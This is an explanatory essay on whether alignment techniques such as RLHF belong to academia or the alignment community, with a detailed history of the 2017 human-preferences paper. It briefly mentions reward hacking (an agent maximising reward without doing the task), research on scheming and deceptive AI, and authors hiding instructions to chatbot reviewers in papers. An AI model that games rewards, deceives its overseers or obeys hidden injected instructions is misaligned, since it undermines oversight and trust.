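# Researchers who moved between academia and the AI alignment community, and how to classify the techniques they made

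## What "academic" and "alignment community" mean, and six ways to apply the labels

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Researchers in the field have developed techniques for training models on human judgments, reading what a neural network represents internally, and steering a model's behaviour while it runs. People in and around the field argue about who deserves credit for these techniques. Most of these arguments are based on the assumption that each technique belongs either to academic machine learning or to the alignment community.

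Many of the people who made the techniques do not fit that framing. Some finished a doctorate, joined a company and left it to found a nonprofit. Others held a university post and a nonprofit post in the same year. Which community their techniques belong to depends on what one chooses to count, and on whether the two communities were separate groups while the work went on. If they weren't, later observers drew the division, and the participants neither recognised it nor acted on it.

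### The institutions behind the labels

Academic machine learning is research that people do at universities and submit to peer-reviewed conferences and journals. Its main conferences include NeurIPS and ICML. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) attributes the field's credibility to public benchmarks for comparing results, reproducibility checklists, the release of code and data, and peer review.

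The alignment community is a looser group of researchers who share a concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meet on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and often draw on the same few funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism from late 2025, traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000 and whose essays and Harry Potter fan fiction drew in many of today's researchers.

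By the time of that article the community had a full set of institutions of its own. It had alignment nonprofits, meaning organisations outside both universities and commerce whose purpose is to reduce risk from advanced AI; Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR are examples. It had fellowship programmes, short research placements that pair newcomers with mentors who work elsewhere. The best known, MATS, saw applications rise roughly twentyfold in three years. And it had money, mostly from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which according to Transformer had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article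 states openly.)

Entry to the Alignment Forum shows how far the alignment community certifies its own members. A newcomer has to win "significant trust" from existing members. The site says newcomers may earn it by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, so a professor who runs an alignment lab would not be admitted for that alone.

The division into two communities leaves out companies. Frontier labs, the firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are neither universities nor nonprofits in the sense above, yet they do a great deal of alignment research. People tend to count a lab's safety team as part of the alignment community when its members post on LessWrong and as closer to academia when they publish at NeurIPS, though often the same people do both.

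### Why many alignment researchers skip the conferences

The two groups differ most visibly in whether they publish in the usual machine learning venues. In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported the reasons non-academic safety researchers tend to give for not doing so. According to Transformer's account of the post, they say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are busy with other things and nobody wants to do it. This is one professor's summary of conversations, not a survey, but the answers are unflattering enough that they seem unlikely to be an agreed public position.

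The better-known defence is that academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, adds that someone who expects human-level AI within two years will not want to spend time writing. The state of peer review is another reason. Reviewing is compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and enough overworked reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML extended its ethics page to condemn the practice. On the same page, ICML forbids authors from retaliating by hiding instructions to the chatbot in their papers.

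Both complaints are fair, but neither explains the division very well, because university researchers face the same slow and erratic refereeing. They post a preprint at once and submit the paper to a conference anyway. Adam Gleave of the nonprofit FAR.AI says people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference opens. Slow refereeing is a reason to post early, but it doesn't explain never submitting. The other answers Krueger collected, about audience and skill, do suggest two groups of people writing for different readers.

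The habit has drawbacks. Scientists earn a good deal of public trust through peer review, credentials and long training, and a field without them has to earn it some other way. Academics in neighbouring fields also complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods, a complaint that recurs in the quarrel between interpretability groups. The distrust has been mutual for some time. Krueger says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, compares the suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

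### A university centre for a subject most universities dismissed

In 2016 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) there. CHAI is a research centre at a leading university, under an established professor, and it works on alignment. Transformer counts Russell among the few established academics who brought the subject to mainstream machine learning researchers in the years after MIRI's launch.

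CHAI is hard to place in a two-community framing because both labels fit it. Its papers carry a Berkeley byline and address the problem that MIRI set out to address. The same facts would support describing the centre as a part of the alignment community based in academia or as academic research on a neglected topic. CHAI's existence shows that an academic could work on alignment in 2016, so the two labels can't be treated as opposites. It doesn't show that academia had embraced alignment by then, if Krueger is right about the mood of the time.

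Researchers also change jobs, so a label that fits someone one year may not fit the next. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and by late 2025 was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hilton went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center. METR, which tests frontier models, began as a project there, and its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs.

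### What rides on the label

*Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy* (Schaffer, 1986), an essay on how scientists come to count as discoverers, opens with Goethe's remark that "every discovery is property". In AI safety, one benefit of being credited with a discovery is funding. A funder who believes that universities produced most of the useful techniques has reason to pay for doctoral students and professors' laboratories, while one who credits a few nonprofits and fellowship programmes will pay for those.

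Hiring works in a similar way. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Where people hire like this, a reputation for having invented things inside the community is worth a lot, and equivalent work that appeared only in conference proceedings may be worth rather little. (The reverse holds for a university hiring committee, which may give a celebrated forum post no weight at all.)

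Credit also affects which problems people take up next. Dan Hendrycks, director of the alignment nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks) "misguided". He attributes the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Whether or not he is right about interpretability, it is plausible that a small number of people decide which past work was important and that students choose problems that attract funding.

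### Six rules for assigning a technique

People who disagree about whether a technique is academic often agree on the facts but use different rules for what counts as academic. There are at least six such rules.

| Rule | The technique takes its label from | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Employer rule | the institutions on the paper's byline | the title page |
| Training rule | the places where its authors learned to do research | CVs, theses, fellowship rosters |
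| Funding rule | whoever paid for the work | acknowledgements, grant records |
| Venue rule | where it first appeared, and for which readers | the earliest dated version |
| Motive rule | the reason its authors gave for doing it | introductions, forum posts, interviews |
| Ancestry rule | the earlier work from which the method technically derives | the method and its citations |

Under the employer rule, anyone can check a label in a minute, and the labels give a decent picture of which institutions supplied the salaries and the computers. But a byline records a researcher's affiliation at only one moment, and it can mislead in both directions. A doctoral student who did the work during a placement at a nonprofit may list only the university, and a professor on leave may list only the company. The rule also needs a third label for frontier labs, or someone has to decide arbitrarily which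 side they belong to.

The training rule labels a technique by where the people who made it trained. It is the right rule for finding out which institutions produce capable researchers, and it shows how much labs and nonprofits rely on doctoral programmes. The rule is hard to apply because people train more than once. A researcher with a doctorate in physics who learned machine learning in a fellowship programme has two plausible places of training, and a paper with eight authors may have a dozen.

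Funding is a better guide to who wanted the work done. Federal agencies have had limited interest in alignment research, so Transformer reports that most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about transformative AI. Classifying work by its funding reveals that dependence, which a byline would not show. But the rule is far too broad. It would count Transformer's own article as alignment-community work. Coefficient Giving also funds universities, so a professor's ordinary laboratory would belong to the alignment community for as long as its grant lasted.

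The venue rule tracks who could have seen an idea and when, which matters more than the byline for questions of priority. A method that appeared on LessWrong in March and at NeurIPS in December reached one audience nine months before the other. The rule fails for techniques that were never shared outside a lab, because they have no venue. From around 2022, frontier labs tightened control over what their staff could publish, and one former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to the publication Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff.

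Many people in the alignment community claim a technique based on motive. They mean that researchers made it because they worried about catastrophe, and that it would not exist otherwise. None of the other rules can express this causal claim. The evidence for motive is soft, though, because researchers adapt what they write to their readers. The same team may tell conference referees that a method improves reliability and tell a forum that it might catch a deceptive superintelligence, and may be sincere both times. Someone applying the motive rule has to decide which document to believe, and should prefer one written at the start of the project to one written after it succeeded.

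The last way is to classify a technique by the earlier methods it derives from, regardless of who made it. Academics tend to argue this way when they object that a "new" technique is an old one under another name, and the objection has force when the derivation is close. But university researchers introduced the first artificial neural networks and formalized backpropagation, the procedure by which a network learns from its errors, so any technique for large language models becomes academic if traced back far enough. The rule is therefore useless unless one fixes in advance how many steps count.

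The six rules can label the same method differently, as an invented but ordinary case shows. A doctoral student lives on a stipend from a Coefficient Giving grant, spends some months at MATS under a mentor from a frontier lab, and posts a method on LessWrong. A year later the student publishes it at NeurIPS with only the university on the byline. The method adapts a ten-year-old technique from a computer vision group, and the student says its purpose is to stop future systems from deceiving their overseers. The method is academic by employer and ancestry, belongs to the alignment community by funding, venue and motive, and could be either by training.

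The rules are suited to different questions, so none is the correct one, but switching between them is a mistake. Crediting universities with every paper that has a professor on the byline, and the alignment community with every paper whose authors mention catastrophe, would count many papers twice. Someone who picks whichever rule suits each case can credit either side with almost everything.

### Boundary work and discovery in hindsight

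Sociologists of science faced this problem long before it came up in AI. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) proposed studying how scientists draw the line between science and other activities in practice, instead of asking what really separates them. He used the term "boundary-work" for attributing selected characteristics to science in order to place some other activity outside it. He argued that scientists do this when they want to expand into territory that another profession claims, keep authority and resources from rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudo-scientists, or protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders when something goes wrong.

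His best example is John Tyndall, the Victorian lecturer who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as pure theory when arguing against engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs were already plainly useful. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith for choosing the description that suited the occasion, because science is both. In another case, anatomists in Edinburgh kept the phrenologist George Combe out of lecture halls and learned societies, while physiological psychology absorbed some of phrenology's ideas. All three of Gieryn's case studies concern the boundary between science and something outside it. He remarked that the same style of argument could also divide disciplines and specialties from one another, but did not work through an example.

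In related work on scientific discovery, Brannigan (1979) asked in *The Reification of Mendel* how an 1866 paper on peas became the founding document of genetics in 1900. Botanists already knew of the paper, and one 1881 book cited it fifteen times as a contribution to the study of hybrids. Its status changed when Hugo de Vries published the same ratios in 1900 and Carl Correns, who had also found them, saw that he had lost the race. Correns received de Vries's paper on 21 April and had his own ready by the following evening. In it he named the result "Mendel's Law" so that de Vries could not claim priority either. Brannigan thought Mendel's real subject was hybrids and the origin of species. Other historians still maintain that Mendel was looking for the rules of inheritance all along, but the account of how Correns chose the label does not depend on who is right.

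Schaffer concluded that "discovery" is a label that a research community applies in retrospect to events it has come to value. William Herschel saw Uranus in March 1781 and took it for a comet for more than a year. Other astronomers had recorded the object before him. Identifying Herschel as the discoverer therefore depends on what astronomers later agreed, as well as on who saw what and when. For a thesis on how research areas emerge, Steve Woolgar interviewed thirty-nine physicists and astronomers who had worked on pulsars, a collection now catalogued as AIP's *Steve Woolgar research materials on pulsars*. Like Brannigan and Schaffer, he set out to explain the stories that scientists tell about a discovery.

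AI alignment already has competing origin stories of this kind. Transformer traces the field to Yudkowsky's work at MIRI. Navaie credits the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom with first describing alignment as a separate, preventive agenda, in publications from 2011 and 2014, and says Russell and others later elaborated it. The accounts disagree about whether professors brought the idea into universities from outside or a professor originated it.

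A boundary can be accurate even if people draw it for their own advantage. The anatomists Gieryn studied had professional reasons to exclude phrenology, but phrenology was also wrong. Finding out whether the academic and alignment communities were separate therefore requires looking at what their members did.

### Four tests for a real division

*Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) uses a distinction from this literature that helps in setting up the tests. A symbolic boundary exists where members agree on what their field is and share an identity, while a social boundary governs access to resources such as money, status and visibility. One can change without the other. The paper summarises an account of nanotechnology in which the founding groups first broadened the definition of the field to bring in allies. Service firms, entrepreneurs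 and university scientists then claimed membership because resources had become available, and the founders narrowed the definition again when their identity and funding came under threat. AI safety has gone from a fringe interest to a fashionable subject within a few years, so anyone who applies the label today to work from 2016 has quite different incentives from the people who did that work.

So the evidence has to date from the time of the work, as far as possible. There are four things to ask of it:

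1. Did people describe themselves as two groups?
2. Did they publish in different places and cite different work?
3. Did they rarely collaborate across the line?
4. Did they do different work because of it?

Self-description is the easiest evidence to find, but it is also easy to read too much into. Krueger's 2023 post is good evidence that at least one well-placed academic saw two groups in that year. His remark about "very fringe" is weaker evidence about earlier years, since he made it in 2025. People can also talk constantly about two camps without placing themselves in either. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines a neighbouring dispute between researchers who study present harms such as bias ("AI ethics") and researchers who study loss of control ("AI alignment"). It argues that the two stereotypes overlap, hide disagreements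 within each group and leave out many actual positions. Yet it also grants that the two groups come from different disciplines and in many cases have had no substantive contact. A division into two groups can therefore fairly describe who talks to whom even if it oversimplifies their opinions.

Publication and citation leave better records. If the division was real at the time, forum posts should mostly cite other forum posts, and conference papers other conference papers, even when they deal with the same problem. If it was drawn later, both should cite a mix of the two. A missing citation is ambiguous, because the author may not have known about the paper or may have chosen not to cite it.

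Co-authorship is the obvious measure of collaboration, but researchers in any specialty write mostly with others in that specialty. A low rate of joint papers between alignment researchers and academics therefore means little unless we know the rate between, say, computer vision and robotics researchers. Shared employers, supervisors and grants also count as contact. By those measures the alignment community looks closely tied to the frontier labs, while its ties to universities are harder to judge from anecdote. Critics of the research on "scheming" (AI systems that covertly pursue goals of their own) complain that its claims come mostly from a small set of overlapping authors in one tight-knit community. A real division would produce that pattern, but the complaint covers only one area of the field.

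The question of whether the work differs is the hardest and, for disputes over credit, the most important. Navaie makes the clearest case for a difference in kind. In this account, mainstream AI research shows what a system can do and reports how well it does on average, while alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do and bound the worst case, because a failure rate of one in a thousand may conceal a catastrophe. This is a persuasive account of what alignment research requires, but there is little evidence so far that alignment researchers work this way. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited independent verification of its central claim. One person coded the papers, the margins of error are very wide, and the pilot included no mainstream papers for comparison. But if most alignment papers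 turn out not to report the worst case, alignment research is more like mainstream research in practice than Navaie's argument suggests.

The words "because of it" in that last question also matter. Two groups may do different work simply because only one has access to frontier models, in which case the cause is computing power, not community membership. Researchers who moved between the communities help separate these causes. If someone moves from a university to a nonprofit and keeps working on the same problem with the same methods, little has changed except the affiliation on their papers. If their problems, standards of proof and intended readers all change within a year, while their access to models stays about the same, then the division between the communities did affect their work.

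The answers may differ, and they may change from year to year. Researchers might have thought of themselves as two groups in 2016 but still collaborated, or they might have shared methods throughout while rarely reading each other's work. A division could also begin as a label and become real once funders, forums and fellowship programmes had organised around it.

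## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a lab paper with academic methods and an alignment motive

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for good performance. OpenAI and Anthropic used it to make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, so either academia or the alignment community would gain credit from having invented it. Later accounts repeatedly cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). Its six authors worked at frontier labs. They adapted methods from academic conferences, and one reason they gave for the work was the risk that AI systems would pursue goals their designers did not intend.

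### From pairs of clips to a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it learns to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for video games, which already have a score, but badly for tasks like scrambling an egg, where a programmer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings. If the definition is only approximate, the robot may learn to maximise its reward without scrambling the egg well.

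Christiano and colleagues replaced the programmer's formula with one that the system learns from a person. They used two neural networks. One, the policy, chooses the agent's actions. The other, the reward model, estimates how good each action is. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
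2. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person prefers one clip, calls them equal, or says they can't compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices that people have made so far.

The third step needs a way to get from rewards, which are numbers, to choices, which are not. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip, and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

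P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking things from paired comparisons that two statisticians published in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the gap matters. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, and the larger penalty shifts the model's estimates further. The method also assumes that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers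 the predicted probability from 0.73 to about 0.71. Without that allowance, a careless click on an obvious pair would count as very strong evidence.

The researchers also trained three reward models instead of one and asked people about the pairs on which the three disagreed most, although their own tests found that this made some tasks worse. They collected comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. Early comparisons don't cover what the agent does later, so people have to keep judging its behaviour as it trains.

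### How many comparisons it took

The main experiments hid the true reward from the agent and tested whether human comparisons could replace it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons per game produced mixed results. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent did better with human feedback than with the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, while the game gives no reward until the agent passes a car. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level.

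Christiano and colleagues then trained behaviours that had no score. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300.

Contractors received a sentence or two of instructions and took three to five seconds per comparison. For an Atari game, the authors estimated costs of about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing. These figures are the strongest support for their claim that the method was cheap enough to use. The evidence for feedback from non-experts is somewhat weaker than it looks, because each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, and the authors judged the clips for two of the robotics tasks and all three new behaviours, including the backflip.

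### What the authors took from earlier work

By 2017 researchers had been training agents on human judgments for years. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, in which a person scores an agent's actions and the agent learns to predict the scores. At NeurIPS 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli presented a method in which a person judges which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. From 2011, Riad Akrour and colleagues published a series of papers on learning a reward from preferences and then optimising it. In 2017 Christian Wirth, Akrour and others published a survey of the subfield, which was known as preference-based reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats theirs as the last comparable survey, and so places the older subfield and RLHF in a single literature.

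Christiano and his co-authors wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. Their work differed from Akrour's mainly in scale. Akrour's group had worked on problems with four degrees of freedom or a small set of discrete states, and could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. The 2017 experiments involved dozens of degrees of freedom or raw Atari screens, and needed deep networks to represent the reward. Akrour also had people compare whole runs. By using short clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

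Wilson's group tested their method on simulated answers drawn from their own statistical model, not on real people, and they assumed that the right reward was the distance from some unknown ideal policy. TAMER used real people, but it learned from ratings instead of comparisons, on tasks that an agent can master orders of magnitude faster.

The authors said their contribution was to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and use it to teach much more complex behaviour. That is a claim about engineering and evidence, and the experiments mostly support it. An academic who credits earlier work with the idea is therefore right, and so is someone who credits this paper with first showing that it would work on hard problems.

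Christiano and colleagues wrote in their June 2017 preprint that their work could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what that reward is. Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI at Berkeley, had co-written the 2016 paper that introduced the framework. In the conference version, Christiano's team cut the paragraph making this comparison and condensed the others, probably to save space. The cut removed the link to the only precedent that came from university researchers working on alignment, so anyone who applies the ancestry rule to the published paper alone will miss it.

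The references are also evidence about whether the two communities were separate in 2017. The six authors cited Bostrom and Russell on misalignment and, a page later, Akrour, Wilson and Knox on method. Two of the people they thanked for reading drafts, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, had co-written one of the earlier preference-learning papers they cited. If the communities had separate literatures, these authors read both. The references don't show whether academics who worked on preferences also read Bostrom. None of the six authors listed a university affiliation.

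### The six authors before and after

Paul Christiano has the most varied career of the six. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then researched alignment at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). By 2021 he was at the Alignment Research Center and was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He later moved to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

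In 2016 Jan Leike wrote a workshop paper on costly reward signals with David Krueger, the professor who in 2023 collected safety researchers' reasons for not publishing. Leike worked at DeepMind in 2017, later joined OpenAI, and took over Christiano's team when Christiano left in early 2021. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with him and four others in 2016. Amodei now runs Anthropic.

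Tom Brown changed jobs while the paper was in press. The preprint gives only a Gmail address for him. The conference version lists him at Google Brain and states in a footnote that he did the work at OpenAI. Shane Legg and Miljan Martic were at DeepMind, where Legg had contributed to the 2015 *Nature* paper on a network that learned to play Atari games.

Christiano's moves let us apply the test proposed earlier, whether a researcher's problems and methods change with their affiliation. He dates his first post on training from human judgments to 2015, two years before he finished his doctorate and joined OpenAI full time. He therefore brought the problem with him, and OpenAI added colleagues, computing power and contractors. He left in 2021 to go back to theory. The kind of work he wanted to do seems to have determined where he worked. One career can't settle the matter for other researchers,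 but his fits poorly with the idea that researchers get their problems from the community they join.

### One sixth of the credit each

The six rules for labelling a technique give very different results for this paper. Suppose each author receives one sixth of the credit, and the rule determines which group gets each share.

| Rule | Academic share | What decides it | Who gets the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
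| Employer | 0 | All six did the work at OpenAI or DeepMind | Frontier labs |
| Training | At least 1/6 | Christiano's doctorate, plus 1/6 for each co-author who trained at a university | Depends on the other five |
| Funding | 0 | The authors thank OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting the work | Frontier labs |
| Venue | 1 | A machine learning preprint, then NeurIPS | Nobody |
| Motive | 0 to 1/2 | Whether the practical reason for the work counts as well as misalignment | Alignment community |
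| Ancestry | 1 | The methods of Akrour and Wilson, and the Bradley–Terry model | Nobody |

The paper's academic share ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the rule, although nobody disputes the facts. Splitting the credit equally among the six authors matters very little. The funding, venue and ancestry rules apply to the paper as a whole, so all six authors get the same label. Only the employer and training rules apply to individual authors, and all six get the same label under the employer rule. The weights would matter more for a paper by two professors and four lab employees, where the employer rule would give academia a third of the credit.

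Several of the entries depend on whether frontier labs count as a separate category. The employer rule gives academia zero only if they do. If there are only two categories and labs that publish at NeurIPS count as academic, academia gets one. The byline is also slightly misleading. Brown did his share of the project at OpenAI, but anyone who copied the affiliations from the conference version without reading the footnote would credit that sixth of the work to Google Brain.

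Under the training rule, Christiano's sixth may not belong entirely to academia. His doctorate was in learning theory, but he was already writing about alignment outside it. If half his relevant training took place in each community, academia gets a twelfth from him.

The venue rule can give opposite results depending on whether it applies to the paper or the idea. The paper first appeared as a preprint written for machine learning researchers, which makes it academic. Christiano described the idea earlier, in a 2015 post, which would place his share of the technique, or perhaps all of it, in the alignment community. But Akrour's and Wilson's 2012 papers are earlier still, so dating the idea to 2015 requires some reason to think the post's idea was different from theirs.

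The best evidence of motive is the paper's introduction, which gives two reasons for the work. Human feedback would let people use reinforcement learning on tasks with no obvious score, and it would be a step towards fixing the mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems. Someone who thinks the first reason was included to satisfy referees will give academia no credit for motive. Counting both reasons equally splits each of the six authors' shares evenly between academia and alignment, so academia gets half the credit.

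The alignment community can clearly claim a share of this paper under only one of the six rules, the motive rule. That share may be well deserved, but anyone who claims RLHF for the alignment community is making a claim about why the authors did the work, and should be ready to defend that claim.

### From Atari to chatbots

Most people who argue about credit for RLHF are thinking of chatbots, which came later. In the course lecture *Lecture 1*, Lambert lists TAMER, the 2017 paper, and a 2019 paper by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues as the early steps, and calls the last the first use of RLHF on language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022 and set the standard recipe.

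The method for language models keeps the reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula, but a person compares two replies to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model learns to score a whole reply. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase this score minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimised hard against it will produce high-scoring replies that read badly, such as very long ones.

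Christiano has described how OpenAI came to apply the method to language models. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford tried it on an older type of language model, but the results didn't look good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined around then, was more convinced that language was the right domain. He started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first project the following year. Because this was a new group of people at the same company, a fair division of credit for chatbots would include many more than six people, though the employer rule would still give the labs nearly all of it.

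### How later accounts assign the technique

Christiano (2023) gave this history in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a LessWrong post from January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was answering critics who thought that RLHF had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable. He wrote that he had wanted to work on more ambitious schemes for supervising AI systems too capable for people to judge unaided, all of which involve learning from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, he recalled, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that such training was impractical for mundane reasons. He had considered demonstrating it with simulated feedback, but Amodei persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

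This is the motive rule in its purest form, but there are good reasons to be careful with it. Christiano wrote more than five years after the work, under criticism, and could speak only for himself. But the introduction to the 2017 paper cites the same worry about misalignment, so he did not invent the motive afterwards. He distinguishes machine learning researchers from alignment researchers in 2017 but remembers sceptics in both groups, so the alignment community as a whole can hardly take credit for backing the idea.

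Christiano also rejects the stronger claim that RLHF would not exist without people who worried about catastrophe. In the comments, he wrote that others would certainly have developed it sooner or later, and that his group did so before it mattered commercially. He doesn't think RLHF research automatically counts as alignment research, because each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. His own early work meets that standard, but a later project that uses the same method to make a chatbot more pleasant may not.

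Christiano's main critic in the comments thought RLHF had mattered more, calling it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. In the critic's view, the release had the effect of roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic also pointed out that Anthropic was the only other lab to have set up its own RLHF pipeline, and that its staff had largely come from the same group. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it easy for many people to try, and because people had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Their views moved closer during the exchange, and by the end Christiano guessed that the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed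 eight to sixteen weeks.

The person who blamed alignment researchers for RLHF gave them the most credit for it, while the technique's best-known inventor argued that it would have happened without him. Both positions make sense in an argument about harm, because credit and blame both depend on what would have happened without these researchers. It is therefore inconsistent to credit the alignment community with RLHF but say it bears no responsibility for the commercial race that followed.

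Academic histories trace the ancestry of RLHF instead. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe it as the culmination of several distinct fields. They start with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which told readers to weigh outcomes by their probability, and continue through Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the theory of rational choice and the control theory of the 1950s. They do this to identify assumptions that RLHF inherited without examination, such as the assumption that a single number can represent what a person prefers. A long ancestry is helpful for that purpose, but it shows the general weakness of the ancestry rule for assigning credit, because neither community can claim work from 1662.

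In discussing recent work, Lambert and colleagues cite both the 2017 paper and the survey by Wirth and others as early RLHF. They trace the language model branch to a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues on how value alignment might scale with learned reward models. They present alignment as a research problem and never treat the people who worked on it as a separate community with a claim to the technique.

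Nathan Lambert has since written the standard textbook on the subject, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It covers the years up to 2018 under the heading of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is close to the name the academic subfield used. The introduction, on the RLHF Book website, describes the founding question as whether basic preference signals could be enough to solve hard problems. That passage gives no indication that anyone involved had been worried about catastrophe.

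Lambert's lectures contain the only clear assignment to a community. In *Lecture 8*, he says preferences became the core of RLHF "as the alignment community looked to optimize for complicated objectives" such as human values. This follows the motive rule, but it assigns only the emphasis on preferences to that community, not the whole method. His list of early steps, which begins with TAMER, follows the ancestry rule. The two statements are compatible, but someone could cite Lambert in support of either side of the dispute by quoting only one of them.

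In the same lecture, he adds that RLHF practice has drifted from its original motivation, and the chapter on preferences on the RLHF Book site makes a similar point. Researchers now mostly use the technique to improve a model's performance on specific skills, and seldom check whether the result reflects any particular set of values. Under the motive rule, the 2017 paper would therefore belong largely to the alignment community, and most current work on the same method would belong to ordinary product development.

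## Mechanistic interpretability: a method name that came to describe its authors

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the inside of a neural network to learn how it turns inputs into outputs. The name originally described their method, but in 2024 two academics argued that people often used it to describe who had done the research.

The inventors of RLHF had read and cited the university research that came before theirs. In interpretability, by contrast, people with ties to the alignment community turned to language models in 2021, and many of them seemed unaware that a university community had been studying these models for about five years. If the two communities were ever separate in practice, the separation should be visible in interpretability.

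### How to reverse-engineer a network

A trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. As it processes a text, it computes further numbers, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read them all, but it is hard to say what they mean. In 2021 a team at Anthropic compared working this out to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

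The standard example is the induction head, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. A language model predicts the next word or symbol in a text. Given "ABABA", it should predict "B". Language models contain components called attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions in the text, and two of them working together can complete the pattern:

1. An early head marks each symbol with the symbol just before it, so every B now carries a record that an A preceded it.
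2. At the final A, a later head searches for symbols that carry the record "preceded by A". It finds the earlier Bs.
3. The later head copies B forward, which makes the model more likely to predict B.

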